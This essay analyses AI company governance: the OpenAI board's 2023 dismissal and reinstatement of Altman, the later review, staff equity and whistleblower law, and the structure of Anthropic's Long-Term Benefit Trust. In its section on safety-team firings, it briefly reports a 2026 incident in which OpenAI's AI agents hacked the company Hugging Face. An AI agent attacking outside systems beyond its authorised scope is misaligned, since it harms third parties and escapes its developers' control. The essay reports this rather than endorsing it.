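The four made several decisions that news coverage tended to treat as one. They dismissed Altman as chief executive under the board's power over officers. They also removed him as a director, which under the 2016 bylaws they could do only as the nonprofit's members. They removed Brockman as chair and as a director but kept him as OpenAI's president. On Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced only that Brockman was stepping down as chairman, though its list of the remaining directors omitted him. He chose to resign from the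 company that day.

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call on Friday. Brockman wrote on X that Sutskever had texted Altman the night before to arrange the call, and that every director except Brockman himself attended. Brockman learned of his own removal minutes later, in what Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists as a separate surprise meeting.

A court might have set the dismissal aside if it had depended on these calls. The 2016 bylaws required 48 hours' notice of a special meeting. Altman waived his right to notice by joining the call, unless he was there to object, but Brockman had no notice of the first call and did not waive his right to it. The signed document was a stronger legal basis, but only if the four directors had first removed Altman and Brockman by written consent and then acted as the whole remaining board. Delaware law lets people sign such consents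 in advance, so consents signed on Thursday could have taken effect in the correct order on Friday.

Altman's lawyers could also have pointed to a conflict between OpenAI's charter and its bylaws. The original charter stated that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws made every director a member, and bylaws are not allowed to contradict a charter. OpenAI may have amended either document by 2023, and no court examined the question.

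On Friday such a defect would hardly have mattered, because the four directors could have called a proper meeting for the following week and won the vote 4–2. By Monday it could have decided the outcome, because Sutskever had changed sides. If a court had put Altman and Brockman back on the board, the six directors would have split 3–3, and a tied vote would not have been enough to dismiss Altman.

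### Who knew in advance

According to Brockman's account in Fan and Nguyen, Murati was the only senior manager who knew about the dismissal beforehand. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Microsoft learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did.

Satya Nadella testified that someone on the board should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He called the episode "amateur city" and said he could never get a clear answer from the directors about what Altman had done, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft's contracts let it take part in "major decisions" affecting its use of the technology, but Nadella seems to have complained about the directors' judgment, not a breach of contract.

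OpenAI's announcement referred to a "deliberative review process". Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Both accounts could be true, since the directors had discussed Altman for some time but seem to have prepared little for the days after the announcement.

### Friday and Saturday: the executives object

SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three other staff, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, left within hours of Brockman. Microsoft at first expressed support for Murati, according to O'Brien (2023). McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

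The directors then met the executive team. According to Sutskever, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even blunter. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no. The executives had no vote, but they were threatening the board with the prediction that staff would leave.

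Toner's answer was legally defensible, since a charity's purpose might be better served if a subsidiary failed than if it continued under a dishonest chief executive. But it was a poor way to persuade several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on the subsidiary, and they later quoted it against her.

The directors also looked for new leadership outside the company. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its management. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, who were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but this is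 only his account.

The board approached Anthropic about a merger, which it could legally do without asking the staff because the nonprofit's directors controlled the business. Completing the merger would have required Anthropic's agreement, and Microsoft may have had a contractual veto. A merger would also have given employees who wanted Altman back no reason to stay.

### Sunday: a third chief executive

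By the weekend the directors were talking to Altman about returning, but it is unclear how willing they were to reinstate him. Altman later testified that he came back at the board's invitation, and on Sunday night he texted Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati replied that the directors were convinced he should go and had explained their reasons to her. These statements may conflict because the board was exploring a compromise that some of its members opposed. According to Field's account of the messages, D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on what Altman called a "configuration". Altman and Nadella told D'Angelo that his version did not work.

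Altman was less certain of winning than he later seemed. He and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he offered to "just walk away if that helps". He also worried that the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

As interim chief executive, Murati rehired Altman. When he asked in a message whether D'Angelo knew, she said yes. Confino cited reports that she wanted to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles. She could hire staff, but the bylaws gave the board control over the chief executive's position, so she could not have restored Altman to his old job or his board seat.

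The directors responded that night by replacing Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also issued a statement defending Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name to it.

Toner and Murati have given different impressions of Murati's role. Murati publicly supported Altman's return from the start, and *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* credits her with leading the effort. Toner testified that complaints from Murati and Sutskever had strengthened the board's case, but that Murati was "remarkably passive" afterwards and showed no interest in telling her team about her role. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not realize that her own support would have done so.

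Toner had a point that the staff might have believed the board if Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, had vouched for it. But the directors were more at fault than Murati, because they had known her for years and named her as successor without making sure that she would defend the decision.

Shear, whom the directors had just hired as their second choice to replace Altman, also threatened to leave. He said he would resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. He had no vote either, so his leverage came from the threat to quit. The directors had the legal right to appoint a fourth chief executive if he left, but each new appointment made it harder to find a credible candidate.

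### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, according to Fan and Nguyen. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified that, within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and any OpenAI staff who followed. Microsoft then assured OpenAI's employees that there were jobs for all of them.

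Microsoft's offer made it easier for employees to leave OpenAI, though it gave Microsoft no say in who ran the company. An employee who resigned in protest on Friday would have given up a salary and a valuable stake for an uncertain future. By Monday the whole staff could move together, keep working under Altman, and use computers that Microsoft already owned. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so OpenAI could do little to stop them.

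Nadella said he made the offer to "hang on to the band". He feared that Altman and Brockman would start their own company or join Google or Musk's xAI. The offer was therefore defensive as well as a way to put pressure on the board.

In a letter released that day, staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned themselves. They wanted two new lead independent directors and proposed Will Hurd, who had left the board that summer, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI," and rejected the idea that the company was moving too fast to be safe. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 signatures at first. Confino reports more than 700 by that evening, and Field reports that the total passed 750, out of about 770 employees.

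Murati was the first to sign the letter. On Sunday night she had told Altman that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. By early Monday she was more hopeful and texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When Scott asked whether it was real this time, she said Sutskever had signed.

Sutskever testified that he changed sides as "a Hail Mary" to save the company, which he feared the instability would destroy. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. Evidence from the lawsuit valued his vested stake at about $4 billion, but he said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing it.

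Sutskever's signature did little to change the board's legal position. The three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could still outvote him 3–1, and could even have removed him from the board by written consent. Reinstating Altman required three of the four directors' votes, so even with Sutskever in favor, at least two of the outside directors had to agree, and nobody had the power to make them.

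### The share sale and the threat of lawsuits

The dismissal also disrupted a planned sale of employees' holdings, and Altman's return allowed it to resume, according to LegalTech News. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was arranging to buy the holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees could not easily sell them otherwise.

The board came under pressure because the buyers could pull out of the sale. The risk of losing the sale made staff more willing to threaten to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easier. However, employees seem to have had no legal right to make the board protect the sale, and Thrive had no vote on who ran the company.

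Some investors discussed suing the directors. This was the only pressure on the board based on a claimed legal right, and the claim was weak because the investors' contracts put OpenAI's mission before profit. The investors could still have alleged bad faith, and defending even a hopeless lawsuit takes time and money. But a judge was unlikely to order a nonprofit to reinstate a chief executive because its subsidiary's investors preferred him.

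OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers was more serious. Microsoft would have had to consider its contracts before cutting off access, and there is no sign that Nadella threatened to do so.

### What the directors could have done

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could lawfully have refused to reverse the dismissal. They could have kept Shear as chief executive or found someone else, elected new directors who supported the dismissal, and accepted whatever resignations followed. Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board and could not vote. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have investigated, since OpenAI was a charity, but a challenge to the board's judgment would have had to overcome the business judgment rule. None of the three seems to have had a financial interest in the outcome, and their reasons concerned oversight of the company. Unless a court found the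 procedure defective, they would probably have kept their seats.

If most of the signatories had followed through and moved to Microsoft, the directors would have been left with OpenAI's name, models and contracts, but too few employees to develop the models. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so Altman's new lab there would not have started from nothing. Vasant Dhar of New York University told Confino that the directors had basically handed Microsoft their intellectual property "on a platter". Nadella likewise said that if OpenAI imploded, the technology "all just doesn't disappear".

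This was a problem for the mission as well as the business. A director who thought Altman too dishonest to run an AI lab might accept OpenAI's collapse in order to remove him. But Altman would then have been running a lab at Microsoft with most of the same colleagues, under a board that answered to ordinary stockholders and outside the control of OpenAI's nonprofit. Toner's argument that destroying the company could serve the mission is much weaker if the staff move together to a richer company than if they scatter or slow down.

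The directors could test the staff's threat to resign only by letting the deadline pass, and they had little reason to think that enough people would stay. Losing even half the researchers would have been hard to recover from. The staff may still have been bluffing. Some may have signed the letter under pressure from colleagues without being willing to resign, and Microsoft would have had to hire hundreds of people at once and compensate them for their stakes in a company valued at $86 billion.

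The directors had better options before Friday. They could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo, secured Murati's public support, told Microsoft in confidence, and prepared an explanation with examples. Each step would have carried some risk that Altman would find out and win back a vote. They chose secrecy to protect their majority, so they had few allies when they announced his dismissal.

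### The settlement

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board.

The outgoing directors won two concessions in return for their votes. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat, and Altman accepted an independent review of the events. The staff had asked for every director to resign and for Hurd's return, and they got neither. The directors could secure these terms because only they had the legal power to elect Taylor and Summers, so Altman needed their cooperation even after almost the whole company had sided with him.

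Witnesses and lawyers disagreed at the trial about who had chosen the new board. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a coup and seize control. His lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Messages sent during the negotiations show that Altman and others consulted Nadella about candidates. Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

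Nadella defended himself by saying that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported. He was legally right, because Microsoft could neither elect nor block a director. But the directors were negotiating with a man who had just offered jobs to their entire staff, so his objections were bound to carry weight. The jury's 2026 verdict for OpenAI and Altman did not decide whether the dismissal had been justified.

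The new board had three members, so any two of them could dismiss Altman, and he had no vote. The nonprofit still controlled the business, and its directors still chose their own successors. Their first tasks were to find more directors and oversee the review.

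## 2024: the review, and new rights for staff and investors

### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who joined under the settlement, oversaw the review that Altman had accepted in order to return. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings that was a few hundred words long. Two years later it had not released the report itself, according to PYMNTS.

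WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to the dismissal. It ruled out as causes any concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The directors had announced that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them, and WilmerHale concluded that the announcement accurately described their decision and reasons. This finding concerns what the directors believed, and OpenAI's summary does not mention any finding on whether Altman had in fact misled them.

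WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it has no duty to do so. WilmerHale did not say whether a careful board would have made the same choice.

The review was more critical of the directors' procedure. They had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry, or let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded that the old board had acted in good faith. The business judgment rule protects only directors who act in good faith, so this finding would have helped the former directors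 if an investor had sued them.

The review was less independent than an outside inquiry would have been. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that reinstated Altman, and they would have had to undo it if WilmerHale had found that he had to be removed. They also chose the firm and received its briefings, and OpenAI decided how much to make public. This does not prove bias, and several findings favored the old directors, but outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed Sutskever's memo or Murati's complaints.

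Musk's lawyers raised a similar objection before the 2026 trial, arguing that OpenAI had disclosed parts of the review while keeping the rest confidential. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She did not allow OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that a prominent law firm had investigated independently, because the jury would have needed "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The verdict for OpenAI and Altman therefore provides no additional support for WilmerHale's findings.

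### A larger board, with Altman on it

Based on the review, the board endorsed its earlier decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. The board also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. With Altman and the three new directors, the board had seven members.

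If all seven directors voted, dismissing Altman now took four votes from the other six, instead of two of three. The proportion was the same, but his opponents had to persuade more people without the plan leaking. Altman was also entitled to notice of special meetings again. Unless the other directors first removed him from the board, they could no longer dismiss him by unanimous written consent, because he would have had to sign it.

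The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and several committees, including one on mission and strategy. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which was a better way to raise concerns than Sutskever's disappearing email, provided that reports reached directors and not only managers. OpenAI announced no change to how the nonprofit elected its directors and no procedure for dismissing a chief executive, so a future board could repeat the mistakes WilmerHale had described and still act within its powers.

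### The former directors reply

In May 2024, after the review had ended, Helen Toner said on a podcast that Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). The same week, she and Tasha McCauley defended the dismissal in an Economist article about how AI companies should be governed.

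Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also cited WilmerHale's finding that worries about the pace of AI development had not caused the dismissal. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that they were rebutting a claim the old board had never made, since its stated complaint was about candor.

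Marcus was right about the stated complaint, and WilmerHale's findings support him. Taylor and Summers's experience of Altman is also weak evidence about his conduct in earlier years, because a chief executive who has just lost and regained his job has strong reason to keep his new directors informed. But Toner's most serious charge, that Altman lied outright, depends partly on conversations that outsiders cannot check, and Altman denies that he meant to deceive anyone.

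### Why the dismissal failed

WilmerHale listed the directors' mistakes, but it isn't clear that the directors lost because of them. At least three explanations fit the main facts, and each has different implications for how a lab should set up its board.

One explanation is that the structure gave the directors power without leverage. They could dismiss Altman, and nobody could replace them, but they had no stockholders behind them, little money apart from what the business raised, and no computers of their own. When the board of an ordinary company dismisses a chief executive, it often knows that the holders of most of the votes will accept the decision, and those holders can help to reassure staff and lenders. OpenAI's directors acted for humanity as a whole, so they had no such group to support them. The best evidence for this explanation is that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner kept a 3–1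 majority to the end and still gave in. However, the same legal power let them keep Altman off the new board and secure the review, and nothing in the structure had stopped them from finding allies beforehand.

The directors may instead have had enough power but used it badly. They named a successor who would not defend the dismissal, told their largest investor one minute before the public, and never gave the staff an example of what Altman had done. The directors of Allegro Development, the Texas software company, also took a founder by surprise, but they had a fellow director ready to take over, and the dismissal lasted. A dismissal can therefore succeed even when it is planned in secret. But Allegro had badly missed its revenue projection, so its staff had less reason to defend the founder than OpenAI's had to defend Altman. Better preparation by OpenAI's directors would also have made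 a leak more likely.

The most pessimistic explanation is that no board could have kept Altman out, because staff held equity and the company depended on one investor. Even if the directors had published a convincing list of Altman's falsehoods and Murati had vouched for it, the share sale would still have been in doubt, and Microsoft would still have had the computers, a licence to the technology, and enough money to hire everyone. Even Emmett Shear, whom the directors had hired to replace Altman, welcomed Altman's return as the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", as Fortune (2023) reported. But this explanation may be too broad, since it implies that hardly any start-up with valuable shares could dismiss a popular chief executive. It also does not explain why senior staff resigned on the first night, before Microsoft had offered them anything.

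Some of the evidence that could separate these explanations probably exists. The order of signatures on the staff letter, matched to each person's holdings, could show whether money and Microsoft's offer drove the revolt. If they did, employees with large vested stakes should have signed sooner than recent hires, and most signatures should have come after staff heard of the offer. The final count cannot settle this because about 97% of the staff signed, which leaves almost no variation to explain. WilmerHale's interview notes might show whether employees would have accepted the dismissal if they had known the reasons, as critics of the directors' handling would expect. Testing the effect of the nonprofit structure would require a similar dismissal at a lab whose stockholders elect the board. If the staff and a main supplier reversed that one too, the nonprofit structure was probably not to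 blame.

Public evidence suggests that the board's poor handling of the removal was the immediate cause of its reversal. The executives turned against the board on Friday and Saturday, when the directors had given them no explanation and Microsoft was still expressing support for Murati. Staff equity and Microsoft's offer then made the mistake almost impossible to fix. The nonprofit structure seems to have contributed least. A board elected by stockholders would have faced the same opposition from staff, and if Microsoft's 49% stake had carried votes, Microsoft would have needed little support from other stockholders to replace the directors.

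### Exit agreements and vested equity

Employees' equity also affected what they could say about OpenAI after they left. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him for life from criticizing the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI's equity was a contractual right to profits, and the contracts let the company cancel it if a departing employee did not sign.

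The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them within days. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. The clause could silence people who believed OpenAI might enforce it, even if OpenAI never did.

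An employee with units worth $2 million, about what Kokotajlo had, would lose $1 million if the board dismissed a popular chief executive and the company's value halved. That employee would therefore have a reason to sign a letter demanding the chief executive's return. Under the old terms, an employee who resigned over the chief executive's conduct and insisted on speaking about it could lose the full $2 million. Equity thus gave OpenAI employees a financial reason to defend Altman, and to keep quiet about him after they left.

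The exit agreements matter for a board's power to dismiss a chief executive because directors depend on insiders for evidence and would naturally question people who had resigned. The agreements probably did not forbid former staff to answer OpenAI's own directors, but someone with $2 million at stake might not have taken the risk.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about advanced AI. As Sayidali and colleagues describe, the signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower law offered them little help, because it protects people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and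 outside experts.

### California's whistleblower law

The California Legislature met part of this demand with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable AI models from retaliating against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes such a risk as a threat that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage. Developers also may not make or enforce contracts that prevent such reports, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An exit agreement like Kokotajlo's could therefore no longer stop a safety researcher from making a report that the law protects, though it might still restrict other criticism.

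The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the new law. According to CalMatters, an employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains that the company must give the reporting employee monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries. It need not send a report to an officer or director whom the report accuses, so a board can learn of a complaint about the chief executive before the chief executive does.

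SB 53, however, covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify. A finance manager who learned that the chief executive was deceiving the board would have no protection under the law. Even a safety researcher might have none if the deception did not involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Most of the old board's complaints about Altman concerned honesty and management, so SB 53 would have covered few of them.

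Who receives the information also matters. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, a research firm that was auditing a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not disclose its specific reasons or connect the firings to METR or the hack.

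Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that the law would not protect disclosures to an outside safety organization, and probably should not. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes him explaining that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock withheld judgment on whether the firings were right, which seems wise, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the researchers' side. Koch writes that Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, and that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

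In a joint letter, the three researchers wrote that the firings had made colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, directors may hear less even through channels that the law protects. An employee who distrusts management cannot easily know whether a report to the board will later look like mishandled information. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A former engineer at Musk's xAI has also sued his company in a California court, claiming it fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

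In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training and requiring stronger cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Neither change would widen the protection for staff. Federal law could also displace the state's rules. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed no binding AI safeguards by October, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

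### Investors make their money conditional

Investors gained stronger protection than staff did, through contracts. OpenAI's earlier investors had signed documents advising them to treat their money as something like a donation. In October 2024, new investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and they could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not turn its business into a conventional for-profit company within two years. They also wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on returns.

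In March 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a larger investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank disclosed that OpenAI would receive $10 billion first and up to $30 billion at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, the second payment could fall to $10 billion, reducing the total to $20 billion. That potential loss of $20 billion was nearly a quarter of OpenAI's valuation in the November 2023 share sale. If the 2024 investors had also demanded their $6.6 billion back, the total loss could have reached $26.6 billion.

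The terms that became public didn't mention Altman or give investors a vote on the chief executive, but they could still have made him harder to dismiss. Suppose the directors had wanted to remove him in September 2025. To restructure in time, OpenAI still had to settle terms with Microsoft and satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a successor would have had less than four months to finish. If the directors thought replacing him would raise the chance of missing the deadline by 25 percentage points, the expected cost of dismissing him would have been a quarter of $20 billion, or $5 billion. A board might accept that cost to remove a dishonest chief executive, but it would need a stronger case than before.

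In November 2023 investors could threaten to sue, but their contracts put the mission first and the business judgment rule protected the directors. Neither protection would have helped OpenAI against the new terms. The business judgment rule can shield directors from liability for a decision, but even if they acted in good faith, the company would still owe any refund due, and investors could still withhold payments whose conditions it had not met.

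The investors might not have used these rights in full. They had just put billions into OpenAI and had good reason not to leave it short of cash. SoftBank could have extended its deadline or bargained for a lower price, but it would have had a strong position in those negotiations because the board needed the money. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

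## 2021 to mid-2026: Anthropic's trust gains the right to elect most directors

OpenAI's nonprofit directors could both dismiss the chief executive and elect the board, but Anthropic separated these powers. Its board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but since late 2024 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with no financial stake in the company, has had the right to elect most of the board. Soon after the company was founded, the documents for its 2021 Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was to elect its first director in 2023. Before then, Anthropic tested the legal design and looked for members, and the committee became the trust.

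### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trace the trust's design to the founders' beliefs about AI. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon, while few laws or norms limited the companies building it. They also thought a lab could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they needed investors. Morley teaches law at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the trust, so this is a friendly insider account.

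Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors. If Anthropic's board kept a chief executive who made money but neglected safety, contented stockholders would have no reason to replace the directors, and nobody else could. Anthropic described the problem as one of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a deal. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over such harms. Anthropic meant the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", one that would hold directors to the public benefit as well as to profit.

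Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in extreme events, not in everyday business. For example, the trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows, which serves an aim instead of particular people. An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Anthropic's trust shares the company's aim of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, balanced against the interests of stockholders and others the company affects. It has places for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

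The trust's key asset is its Class T stock, which has almost no claim on Anthropic's profits but lets the trustees elect and remove particular directors. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to the pseudonymous forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The Class T share does not let the trustees dismiss the chief executive. If they lost confidence in Amodei, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who shared their doubts. The trustees also have no power over seats that other stockholders fill, so they could not remove Amodei from the board even if the directors fired him.

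This arrangement could make a dismissal either harder or easier to reverse than OpenAI's was. In November 2023 nobody could replace the OpenAI directors who held out against Altman. Immediately after a dismissal, Anthropic's trustees could replace the directors they had elected, so staff and investors who wanted the chief executive back would have a small group to pressure. But if the trustees stood by the directors, the board would have outside support that OpenAI's directors lacked, though that support would not include money or computing power.

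The trustees also receive advance notice of some major steps. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter from Delaware and reports in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that transferring stock with half or more of the votes requires five days' notice. According to loops, the trustees also receive notice before the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Under the terms public at the time, the trust would mostly have had to do so through its directors.

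A separate agreement lets trustees ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. OpenAI's former directors complained that Altman withheld information from them, and trustees are less involved in the business than directors are. Trustees who wanted to know whether a chief executive was misleading the board would be asking the company that the chief executive runs.

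### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran health and development charities; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. According to Morley and colleagues, they must consider the views of the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone. Amodei can therefore influence, but not veto, the choice of trustees, who elect most of the board that can dismiss him.

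Trustees serve one-year terms, which the designers describe as a way to make them re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easier to drop a dissenter, and in a group of three or four, dropping one or two members can change the majority.

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July. They would therefore lose no money if dismissing the chief executive lowered the company's value. But a trustee who hoped to work at Anthropic could hurt their chances by opposing its chief executive. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced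 him as a trustee.

Cuéllar's departure left three trustees in early October: Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined on 21 October. Matheny and Christiano had left within a year of the trust's launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may matter less in a case like Altman's, where the directors' main complaint was about honesty. If a chief executive were accused of releasing a dangerous model, trustees without technical training would have to rely heavily on other people's judgment.

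### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money quickly, so the trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November, two and a half years before the deadline. Anthropic had chosen a gradual handover partly because it wanted to be able to correct an untested design and thought that a young company works best when few people have to agree.

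The trust was slower to use its right. It was supposed to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, came next. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him, but loops infers that the trust did, because the other stockholders' seats were full.

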